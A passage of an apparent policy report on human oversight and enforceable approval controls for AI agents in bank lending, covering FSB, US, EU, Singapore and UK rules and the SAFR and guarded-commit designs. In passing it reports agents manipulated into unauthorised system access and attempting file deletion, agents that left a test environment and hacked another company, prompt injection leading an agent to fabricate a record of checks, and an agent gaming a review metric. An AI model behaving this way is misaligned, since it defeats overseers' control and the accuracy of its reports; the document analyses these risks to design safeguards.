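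Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. That power comes from the law, not the guidance, so a bank that relied on unchecked agents for its lending could presumably face action for unsafe practice too.

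A bank could still choose to apply the guidance to its agents. Under that guidance, if an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve expects the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, warn the people affected, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This can go wrong, as it did at JPMorgan in 2012, when reviewers approved a new risk model with a condition that nobody followed up.

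Under the guidance, banks should assess risk across models as well as for each model. Models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail together. Agents that run on the same language model fit that description, so a bank would need to assess them together.

The OCC's later guide for examiners narrows the gap for national banks by warning about people who just click "approve". Other US rules apply to the result. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is binding, lets applicants, including businesses, obtain the main reasons for a refusal. The bank must be able to give the true reasons, but it may choose where to place the person who verifies them.

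### Triggers for asking a person

The Financial Stability Board published its final report on 15 October 2026, four months after the draft. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across the organisation and eight on managing each system throughout its life. Firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

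One of the eight concerns human oversight. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) ("FSB proposes risk-based human approval for AI agents") reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The final text adds that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The draft had already proposed approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a threshold.

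A trigger, or escalation rule, works only if whatever applies it can detect the condition. Suppose a bank sends a loan to an analyst whenever debt exceeds 4.0 times EBITDA. The packaging company's true ratio is 4.5, but the agents report 3.0, so the rule doesn't fire. A rule that sent every loan above $5 million to an analyst would have fired, because the amount comes from the customer's application, not the agents' work. Banks would do well to base at least some triggers on facts the agents don't produce, such as the size of the loan, the type of borrower or whether anyone can undo the next step.

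Triggers can also apply to actions an agent takes along the way. In one of the Board's case studies, testing at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission. DIGIT reports that one agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer who read only the finished document would see neither attempt. A system that blocks deletions until someone approves them doesn't rely on the reviewer to notice the attempt.

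The Board had practical reasons for stopping short of constant supervision. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Board's draft warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to intervene quickly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the draft's advice on oversight as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. AI is fast enough to monitor other AI, but like other automated gates, it can share the agents' blind spots.

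The Board also lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI, which is relevant to any plan to call people in only when a trigger fires. An analyst who extracts figures from accounts every day knows where companies put awkward liabilities. If she sees only two or three escalated cases a week, she may lose that knowledge before the bank needs it. A bank could set aside some ordinary loans for people to analyse from scratch, which would also let it compare the agents' work with theirs.

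### The end of the "synthetic employee"

The June draft suggested that firms could consider treating agents as "synthetic employees" and adapting their personnel controls accordingly. The final report drops this idea and instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The Board attributed its stronger advice on agents to comments on the draft, growing interest from financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, according to CNA. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by Khaleej Times, 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots. Policymakers had also become more worried about AI systems bypassing safeguards, particularly after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and hacked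 Hugging Face, another AI company. These factors don't explain why the Board removed the comparison with employees, but the replacement wording suggests a reason.

The comparison between agents and staff has some merit because banks already know how to control staff, and those controls carry over to agents quite well. An employee has a manager, limited access to systems and a limit on what she may approve, and a second person checks her work (maker-checker).

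But banks also relax their checks on employees who have earned trust, and comparing agents to employees could mislead here. An analyst who has read footnotes correctly for two years will probably read them correctly next month. The final report warns, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets a new tool or prompt. After such a change, two years of good memos might no longer be a reliable guide to the agent's work.

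Giving agents goals causes another problem. An analyst told to reduce the number of memos that credit officers send back will probably try to write better memos. An agent with the same goal might learn that officers return fewer memos when the paragraph on other liabilities is short, and keep it short. The bank would see its return rate fall and might conclude that it could remove a checkpoint.

### The industry's objections

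The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, responded to the Board's draft in July. It welcomed the Board's work but asked for an approach based on principles and objected to the practices and case studies becoming prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). The American Bankers Association and its German and Spanish counterparts also sent comments (FSB, 2026).

There is reason to object to the Financial Stability Board's draft even though it is voluntary, because supervisors can come to expect what it advises without anyone passing a rule. The Board described the draft as a menu and disclaimed any intention to set an international standard. But the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors, and its *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) recommends that firms compare their own governance with them. An examiner who has read that one bank requires approval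 above a certain amount may ask the next bank why it doesn't, even though that amount could be quite wrong for the second bank's loans.

The objection is a good one for placement. The earlier calculation showed that the best position for a reviewer depends on a bank's mix of errors, so a fixed rule would be wrong for some banks. Extra approvals also slow a bank down, and the Board counts a reduced ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI.

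But principles alone are weak, because almost any bank can claim that its oversight is "appropriate and effective", even one whose officers sign thirty memos a day without opening the accounts. The final report partly addresses both concerns by asking firms to have triggers and letting them choose the conditions. Supervisors could go further, without dictating where review takes place, by asking each bank to show how many planted errors get past its chosen checkpoints. A bank with a good reason to rely on final sign-off could use the results to justify that choice.

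### Singapore and the United Kingdom

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises DBS, opened a consultation on proposed guidelines for AI risk management that directly cover agents. Firms would have a year to comply after the final version is issued. They would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and set their controls, including human oversight, to match.

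Reliance is a useful measure because it depends on what people do with the output. DBS leaves the final decision on a loan to its credit managers. If they changed only one in a hundred of the agents' memos, the bank would be relying on the agents a good deal, regardless of its written policy.

The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. This is close to the SCHUFA test. But the Act also permits most such decisions if the firm informs people and offers them human intervention, so a British lender has more freedom than an EU lender to decide without human review until a customer objects.

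### Agreement, conflict and evidence

| Text | Force | Consumer loan | Company loan | Money-laundering work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Yes | No | Significant decisions about a person |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Law, from July 2027 | Taking on the customer | Taking on the customer | Refusing or dropping a customer |
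| SR 26-2 | Guidance | Statistical models only | Statistical models only | Statistical models only |
| Financial Stability Board | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The texts generally call for closer review when the stakes are higher, and for reviewers with the power to change the result. They differ on whose interests determine the stakes. EU laws mostly protect individuals, so a €500 overdraft can receive more legal attention than a $10 million company loan. Supervisory guidance focuses more on the bank's own safety, so the company loan would take priority under it.

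This difference can produce a conflict. If a consumer lender's agents seek human approval only when a trigger fires, every refusal without a trigger is solely automated and falls under Article 22. The lender then needs either one of the article's exceptions or a trigger that fires on every refusal. Such a trigger gives rejected applicants the human review they need, but leaves approvals to the agents, including mistaken ones that lose the bank money. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that following its practices does not release a firm from local law, so a bank in the EU would have to satisfy Article 22 first and pay for any review of approvals in addition.

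The texts also differ on when people should be involved. Article 14 concerns oversight while a system is running. SR 26-2 focuses mainly on validation before first use and monitoring afterwards, and the Consumer Credit Directive adds a review when a customer asks for one. A bank can comply with all three without anyone comparing an extracted table with the accounts.

Supervisors have based these positions mainly on experience. The Federal Reserve cites fifteen years of supervision and industry feedback. The Financial Stability Board drew on surveys, published work and discussions with firms, and illustrated its draft with cases from firms that had adopted AI. Firms that abandoned a system after its reviewers missed too much are less likely to volunteer as case studies.

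The SCHUFA judgment relied on a national court's finding that people at banks followed a low score in almost every case. The finding doesn't show how often they were right to follow it, which a bank would need to know before deciding whether to move its reviewers.

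## Designs that make approval enforceable and recorded

A bank can require a credit officer to approve every large payout, but an agent that holds the password to the payment system can send the money without her approval. This was less of a problem before agents, because the person who approved an action often carried it out too. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who approves a change to shared code and makes it under her own login. When an agent holds the login, approval becomes a click in a separate program, and nothing forces the agent to wait for it.

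In two designs from 2026, an agent's action again depends on approval. SAFR, from Singapore, tests each action an agent proposes to determine whether it needs human review. The guarded-commit design blocks an action until there is an approval for that exact action.

### Testing each action before it happens

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) as a white paper on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" is the moment when an agent tries to act. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, but not DBS, as having developed SAFR with MAS.

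Banks do not have to follow the paper. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum's legal commentary *Singapore* still advises firms to expect questions about SAFR at inspections, because MAS's earlier voluntary AI frameworks now shape its discussions with firms.

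Before an agent acts, SAFR requires a structured record, called a governance envelope, of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that use the envelope.

The identity component looks the agent up in the bank's register before any other check. A request from an unregistered copy of the payment agent stops at this step.

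The controls repository holds rules from regulation, the bank's own policies, product terms and customers' instructions. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, divides these into rules that have a definite answer, such as exposure limits, and rules that often give only a probability, such as those on whether the evidence is good enough.

The disposition engine checks the proposed action against the rules and assigns one of four outcomes. It factors in whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly the action could harm a customer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the request is.

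The audit log records the envelope, the agent's authority, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and the time each stage took. The system can add entries but not change old ones, and any tampering leaves a trace.

In the packaging loan, the four outcomes might look like this:

| Outcome | What the agent asks to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | Open the manufacturer's annual accounts | The agent opens them at once |
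| Observe | Search an industry database that no agent has used before | The search goes ahead, with a flag for someone to look at it |
| Escalate | Pay out the $10 million | The payment waits for a person to approve or reject it |
| Deny | Pay the money into an account that is not in the loan agreement | The engine refuses |

In SAFR, "escalate" is a human checkpoint and "deny" is an automated gate. "Observe" is closer to human-on-the-loop oversight, because the action doesn't wait for approval. The bank decides which outcome applies, so it could let the engine pay out a $20,000 loan automatically. Charltons Quantum describes SAFR as putting a coded checkpoint in place of a human approver. A bank that adopts SAFR could therefore have fewer human approvals than before.

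When SAFR calls for human review, it improves on many existing alerts. In a passage quoted by Boksic, the white paper describes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Knight Capital's staff received 97 such emails on the morning of its losses. If SAFR escalates a payment and nobody reads the message, the payment is late, which is usually much better than a wrong payment. The bank still has to decide how long to wait and who takes over if the reviewer is away. In its guidance on agents, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists approval workflows without timeouts or fallbacks as a common mistake.

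According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can build agents that produce the envelope themselves or install a gateway that intercepts requests from agents it already has. An agent that produces its own envelope may give a false account of its work. The white paper acknowledges that a hidden instruction in a borrower's document could lead the agent to invent a consistent list of checks it never made. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the requests the agent sent. Boksic's company, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sensible whoever supplies them.

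The companies involved have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client engagement. The MAS announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), does not include counts of the actions the engine escalated or the mistakes people then caught. MAS plans further pilots and later versions of the paper, which could supply those figures.

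### An approval for one document and one action

In the guarded-commit design, neither the agent nor the reviewer holds the password or other credential for the final action. Only a separate piece of software, the commit adapter, holds it. The agent that wants to pay out the loan has to ask the adapter, which looks for an approval in a ledger whose old entries nobody can change. The adapter makes the payment only if four conditions hold:

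1. The work reached the payment by a planned route, and passed a checkpoint of the right kind on that route.
2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the bank's policy, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The document behind the payment is exactly the one the reviewer approved.
4. If the approval came from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, it met the conditions for using one.

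The second condition rules out approvals that are out of date. Suppose the bank lowers its debt limit from 4.0 to 3.5 times EBITDA on Tuesday. A transaction that begins on Wednesday can't use an approval the officer gave under the old limit.

For the third condition, the system compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if even one digit in the file changes. If the officer cuts the loan to $8 million, the ledger stores one hash for the original, one for her edit and one for the edited version, and the adapter acts only on the edited version. If an agent later changes the account number, the hash no longer matches and the adapter blocks the payment.

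The fourth condition lets the system reuse an earlier decision if the policy is the same, the relevant facts match and the first reviewer's authority is still valid. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision. A bank's policy may also allow an automatic rule to approve certain cases. A valid approval in the ledger therefore doesn't always mean that a person looked at the case, though the record shows which kind of approval it was.

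If the payment system fails after the approval is recorded in the ledger, the adapter retries with a code derived from the approval record. A payment system that recognises the code can avoid paying twice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared their design with GitHub's controls on code changes, the permission prompts in coding agents, and several kinds of workflow software. None met all four conditions without extra work. Coding agents, for example, often ask before running a command but keep no approval record that a later step can check. The designers used their own criteria for the comparison, and they accept that their design adds little where a bank's existing system already does the same things.

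### Covering every route to the payment

Bindschaedler and colleagues call the first condition barrier coverage. It means that every route to the action must pass a suitable human checkpoint. Suppose a bank's pipeline has three routes to a payout:

- **Smaller new loan:** draft memo → credit officer → payment
- **New loan above $5 million:** draft memo → senior credit officer → payment
- **Renewal:** last year's memo → agent updates the figures → automated gate → payment

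The renewal route has no human approval step. An auditor reading the approval log could easily miss this, because the log would contain thousands of genuine approvals of new loans. To find the gap, she would have to trace every route back from the payment.

The bank could add a credit officer to the renewal route. It could instead put one checkpoint just before the payment, where the three routes meet, but the reviewer there would need the authority to approve every kind of loan. The design supports either arrangement. It would also reject the plan if a relationship manager with no lending authority replaced the senior officer on the second route, because a checkpoint of the wrong kind does not cover the route.

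A program called the validator checks the plan before work starts. At the end, the adapter compares the plan with the steps the pipeline took. This second check is needed because agents choose some of their own steps and may depart from the plan. The software that runs the pipeline records the steps, so the language model can't misreport them.

In return, the bank has to write down every permitted route in advance. The plan can't contain open-ended loops, so if it lets a credit officer send a memo back for redrafting three times, the officer can't send it back a fourth. This design may suit payouts, which follow a few standard routes, better than an investigation where each question depends on the previous finding.

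### Tests on 271,035 past decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 plans that they generated in 333 different shapes. They left some plans sound. In others, they removed a checkpoint, inserted one of the wrong kind or covered only some of the routes. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The team calls this a unit test, a check on one part of a program. It shows that the validator catches the faults its designers planted, but not how well the system would resist an agent looking for a way around the adapter.

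They then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases, made up of 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations for Wikipedia and 1,447 records from a writing assistant. None came from a bank. The data included the final text in 252,386 cases, and replaying the record reproduced its stored hash in all of them.

A matching hash proves that the system can recover the same text, but not that the reviewer read it, saw all the relevant evidence or made the right decision. The replay also doesn't test whether the adapter would have stopped an unapproved action, because all the actions had already happened. The data included no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the team used invented credentials to test that part of the fourth condition.

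The past cases are more informative about skipping reviews. The team calculated how many decisions the system could have carried over from earlier ones and how many more it could have left to automatic rules, then compared the results with what people had decided.

| Work | Reviews skipped by reuse | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
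| Code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% | about 38% |

Credit memos probably resemble code changes more than writing suggestions. A decision can be reused only when the facts that matter match exactly, and two borrowers rarely have the same accounts. Reusing decisions would therefore save a bank little review work, and most of any saving would have to come from rules.

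The translation rule shows how that can go wrong. It skipped review of short passages on low-risk subjects if the terminology and structure passed automated checks. In about 63 per cent of the cases that the rule added, the person had changed the text. The team could explain only some of the differences, but in those cases people had mostly smoothed clumsy sentences or moved phrases, which the automated checks did not cover. The edits were not necessarily improvements, and a clumsy sentence does less harm than a bad loan. Still, a bank that skipped review of every renewal with acceptable ratios would also be assuming that software can measure whatever a reviewer would have objected to.

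The ledger helped the team trace the problem to one rule. If a bank found that its renewal rule was too generous, it could use the ledger to list and reopen every loan the rule had approved, without rereading the rest.

### Ranking agents to set the triggers

Both designs leave the bank to decide which actions need human review, as does the Financial Stability Board's advice to have risk-based triggers. A bank could decide by ranking agents according to their autonomy, how hard their actions are to undo and how far the harm could reach.

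Several texts already contain parts of such a ranking. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers, "autonomous", "notify" and "approve", which closely match SAFR's auto-execute, observe and escalate. In its January 2026 framework for agents, Singapore's media and digital technology regulator (IMDA) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

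A bank might score each agent from 1 to 3 on each measure, with 3 the most worrying:

| Agent's task | Autonomy | Hard to undo | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract figures from accounts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Write the risk narrative | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pay out a loan | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Update the pipeline's definition of debt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Requiring approval whenever an agent scores 3 for difficulty of undoing or for reach would work better than using the total score alone, because writing a draft and paying out $10 million both total 5. Payouts and changes to the definition of debt would then always need a person's approval. The narrative agent would run under observation, and the extraction agent would run freely.

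A bank should score reversibility by how likely someone is to notice a mistake while there is still time to correct it. An investigator can reopen a closed money-laundering alert at any time, but once an agent has closed it, nobody has a reason to look at it again. Closing an alert might well deserve a 3 on that basis.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a way to check such scores. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and describe the paper as preliminary. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default by the share of the money they would lose and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula to agents:

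expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

"Blast radius" is their term for the reach of the harm. Suppose the payment agent sends one payout in 10,000 to the wrong account and the bank recovers half the money. The expected harm on a $10 million loan is then 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500. If one extraction in 500 leads to a loan that fails, and the bank loses 40 per cent of it, the expected harm is 0.002 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $8,000. The figures are invented, but they show how the agent with the lowest score can do the most harm on average.

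Worst-case losses matter as well as average ones, because a bank might survive a steady trickle of bad loans more easily than one enormous payment it can't recover. Nagaraj and Lee treat the worst cases separately from the expected ones. They prove that, for irreversible harm, neither detection nor attempts to reverse the harm can replace prevention. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This fairly describes a manager who watches payments as they go out, or an auditor who samples them a month later, but not a checkpoint that holds the payment until someone approves it and that the agent can't bypass. The result is therefore a good argument for making the checkpoint before a payout enforceable instead of relying on a monitor there.

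Scoring agents one at a time also misses the faults they share. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents doesn't reduce the effect of a fault in a language model they all use. The extraction agent scores 1 for reach because it handles one memo at a time, but an update to its language model could affect every memo in the bank, so the update needs its own score and trigger.

### Approval without understanding

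A credit officer with thirty memos to read can satisfy every condition in the guarded-commit design by clicking "approve" thirty times without reading them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the design establishes that a valid decision covers the action, but not that the reviewer, the policy or the automatic rule was right.

Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders would have had an excellent approval record. Three people approved it, all with the authority to do so, and the payment used exactly the settings they had approved.

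The records can still help a bank study its reviewers. SAFR's log includes the time each stage took, so it would show if an officer approved a $10 million loan after nine seconds. A longer time wouldn't prove that she reviewed the loan carefully, because she may have been doing something else. The guarded-commit ledger also preserves the evidence the system showed her, so the bank can check whether it included the accounts. She had little chance of finding the missing $12 million without them, though their presence would show only that she could have looked at them.

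Bindschaedler and colleagues regard how to choose the evidence reviewers see as an unsolved problem. The ledger records what reviewers saw and decided, but not what they would have decided with different documents or a different layout. A bank would need to run experiments to find that out.

IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective. If a bank plants errors in memos to measure how often reviewers catch them, the commit adapter could keep a list of those memos and block payment on them, whatever the credit officer decides. The officer would not need to know which memos were on the list.

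The guarded-commit design covers only one decision-maker per checkpoint, so it leaves out the joint approvals that banks often require for large loans. Bindschaedler and colleagues think their conditions would extend to several approvers, but say the bank would then have to deal with conflicts of interest and establish whether the approvers were independent. The design's guarantee fails if someone gains control of the adapter, the validator, the ledger or the software that manages the transaction.

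Someone who can edit the rules can get around a control without breaking into the system. At Citigroup, traders changed a limit on order sizes hundreds of times without the required approval. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes SAGE-Fin, a control system for financial agents that requires authority for rule changes too. Before a new rule takes effect, it goes through validation and a trial in "shadow mode", in which it runs without affecting real decisions. The bank can also roll it back.

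*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that software that permits or blocks single actions doesn't show a supervisor or business partner what the whole system may do, or how good the evidence for those permissions is. It proposes a published profile that sets out the limits, with runtime controls to enforce them. A supervisor could then compare the stated limits with the log to check whether the agents stayed within their permissions, but this wouldn't show whether their analysis was sound.

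### Errors that do harm only when someone relies on them

The packaging loan would pass through SAFR. Each agent has permission for its own step, and a rule on the debt ratio would test the false figure. The engine would escalate the pipeline's request to pay out the $10 million to the credit officer, who would read a consistent memo and approve the payout. The guarded-commit adapter would then find a valid approval and send the money.

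The harmful step was saving a table with one loan missing, and no sensible action-based trigger would stop an agent from saving a table. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is aimed at agents that can act on their own, not ones that only produce recommendations for people to review. Approving a credit application counts as an action, but drafting the memo behind it may not. The line isn't rigid, because the use cases in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) include agents that review documents and write structured assessments. SAFR's evidence rules could require a page reference for every figure, but that wouldn't reveal a missing loan.

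*Context Is Not Authority* goes further towards an answer with SAGE-Fin, which controls both the step from information to a financial claim or recommendation and the step from a recommendation to an action. It puts a proposed claim into a structured form, links it to supporting evidence and identifies what that evidence doesn't cover. In a credit pipeline, "total debt is $24 million" would then need its own authorisation before a later agent could use it. This is the right place for the control, but whether it would find the missing loan depends on what counts as enough evidence. The $24 million figure would pass a rule that required only a source, but might fail one that required an explanation of every liability in the accounts.

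A bank could get a similar result by applying the guarded-commit design to a handoff. This would extend the design, which Bindschaedler and colleagues intend for irreversible actions outside the system. They see no need for human review of everything else. The protected action would be releasing the table to the calculating agent. The required evidence would include the full accounts with their notes, and the checkpoint would accept a decision only from an analyst trained to read them. If she corrected the debt to $36 million, the hash would ensure that the later agents used her version.

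This would take the analyst as long as any other review at that point. The software would guarantee that she had the accounts and that no table went forward without her decision, but she would still have to read the note about the loan from the related company.

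## Who answers for an error that a reviewer approved

A complete approval record shows who approved the packaging loan, but not who deserves the blame if it goes wrong. Suppose the bank has added a check at the first handoff. A junior analyst compares the extracted table with the accounts, overlooks the note about the $12 million loan from a related company, and releases the table. The credit officer reads the memo, sees debt of 3.0 times EBITDA and signs. Two years later, the manufacturer can't make its debt payments, and the bank loses $4 million.

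Neither the analyst nor the officer knew about the $12 million. Responsibility therefore depends on who could have known and who had the power to stop the loan.

| Person | Could have known? | Could have stopped the loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Junior analyst | Yes, she had the note | Only by correcting the table |
| Credit officer | Only by opening the accounts | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Pipeline owner, who set the agents' limits | Not about this loan, but tests could have shown that the agent misses such debts | Yes, with a rule or a better gate |
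| Head of lending | Not about this loan, but he could have asked how many errors the reviewers miss | Yes, by holding back the pipeline |

The analyst's responsibility also depends on how much time the bank gave her. If she had 15 minutes for each table, she should probably have read the notes, but if she had only three, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that target.

The handoff check catches some errors, and it also changes how to judge the officer for the ones it misses. She can reply that a trained colleague compared the figure for the company's debt with the accounts, which is how banks normally divide work. That gives her a better excuse than if she had relied on a machine's unchecked figure.

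### The controls a bank already has

Under maker-checker, the person who prepared a document and the person who approved it normally both answer for a mistake in it. When an agent prepares the table, only the analyst who checks it is left to answer. A bank could make a second person accountable again by treating the pipeline's owner as the maker of everything the agents produce, which would give the owner a personal interest in how often the extraction fails.

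Banks also divide control into three lines of defence. The first is the business, including the relationship managers who bring in loans, and it owns the risk. The second is the risk function, which sets limits and challenges the business. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs. The lines are supposed to be independent, but DBS is giving its credit agents to both relationship managers and credit risk managers. If the first two lines at any bank work from the same agent-produced table and the agents leave out a loan, neither line will see it there.

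For models, the main safeguard is effective challenge. SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance, defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on those reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 successor, SR 26-2, keeps the idea but replaces incentives with independence. SR 11-7 already treated separation from the developers as a source of good incentives, so the change is smaller than it looks. The Federal Reserve still mentions incentives elsewhere, as a possible conflict of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not the organisation chart, so having a separate validation department does not prove effective challenge.

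SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents, but its conditions of expertise, independence and standing are a useful test of the two reviewers. The analyst has the expertise to read accounts and is independent of the deal, but may lack the standing to hold up a $10 million loan. The officer meets all three conditions but didn't have the accounts, and the conditions don't include access to evidence.

### A named senior manager

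Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager of a bank has a Statement of Responsibilities that sets out what he or she answers for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the regulator can act against the manager if it proves that he or she failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

A bad loan is not a breach in itself. The regulator would have to show something like inadequate control over lending, and that the head of lending had neglected it. The head of lending would not have to read the footnotes in every borrower's accounts. But if he had never asked how often the agents left out a debt, or had seen poor test results and done nothing, he would struggle to show that he took reasonable steps.

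A 2023 penalty suggests how the test applies to technology. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. He had accepted, without enough challenge, a supplier's assurance that it was ready. A manager who accepts a software company's assurance that its agents read accounts reliably could be in a similar position.

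### Applying the regime to autonomous systems

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine the long-term effects of AI on retail finance. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) grades AI systems by what is left for people to do. He judges that the Senior Managers Regime works well where a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it, or decides after hearing its recommendation. The regime is harder to apply where the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. It comes under the most pressure where the AI acts within set limits and a person only monitors. Accountability is still formally clear then, but managers may struggle to show that they had meaningful control.

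The packaging loan is a company loan, so it falls outside the review's retail scope, but the regime covers it and the grades are easy to apply. Officially, the agents recommend and the officer decides, an arrangement in which Mills sees little difficulty. If the officer has thirty memos to review a day and doesn't have the accounts, she is closer to authorising what the agents have prepared. Without a check at the handoff, nobody approves anything between the extraction and the finished memo. The bank's policy may therefore describe the pipeline as less autonomous than it is in practice.

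Mills warns that greater autonomy could open a gap in which the regulator can't identify who was in fact responsible. But he says the gap might not grow, because future models may be less opaque and better testing tools may help managers take reasonable steps. He does not want to weaken personal accountability, which he sees as a restraint on firms that might otherwise treat fines as a price of growth.

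Firms wanted to know what the present model of accountability requires, and none asked for a different one, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). The review therefore recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and how firms should exercise accountability across connected systems. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) adds that, under the review's approach, firms will need to decide where to require human approval, what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges. The problems in the packaging loan were in roughly these three areas.

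The UK has no AI-specific regulation for financial firms, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so supervisors have to apply general rules. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised their approach as "wait and see" in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January. The Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability for harm caused by AI, including the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected the criticism and replied that existing rules already apply to AI.

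In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, in response to the Committee's recommendation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) says the FCA describes the collection's 20 short case studies as illustrative. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek expert help where they need it. The FCA also found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems arose, staff had no clear way to challenge a decision, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

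Rundle (2026), a lawyer at BCLP, objects that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because the head of lending learns that he must take an active interest in the agents, but not how much testing would be enough or what share of errors his reviewers may miss. The FCA argues that no single standard fits every firm, but it could still ask each manager to choose and justify a figure.

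### The nearest person takes the blame

The Senior Managers Regime puts responsibility near the top of a bank, but after a failure people often blame someone more junior. Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a system he had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

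One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, and a light on their control panel misled them because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

The memo misled the credit officer in much the same way, because it showed the ratio the agents had calculated but not the company's actual debt. Her signature is the most visible human act in the file. If the bank disciplines her and carries on as before, perhaps nobody will ask why the checking agent never had the accounts or why no rule covered loans from related companies.

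The analyst fits the description less well, because she had the evidence and could have corrected the table. But she is also easy to blame, because she is junior and anyone who opens the accounts after the loss will find the note in a minute and wonder how she missed it.

The officer is also partly answerable. She accepted the authority to lend, and if she could have requested the accounts but didn't, she had more control than the theory assumes. She is in a crumple zone only to the extent that the bank denied her the time or the documents. Elish's cases show that people can be blamed for errors they had little control over, but not how often this happens.

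### Tracking and tracing

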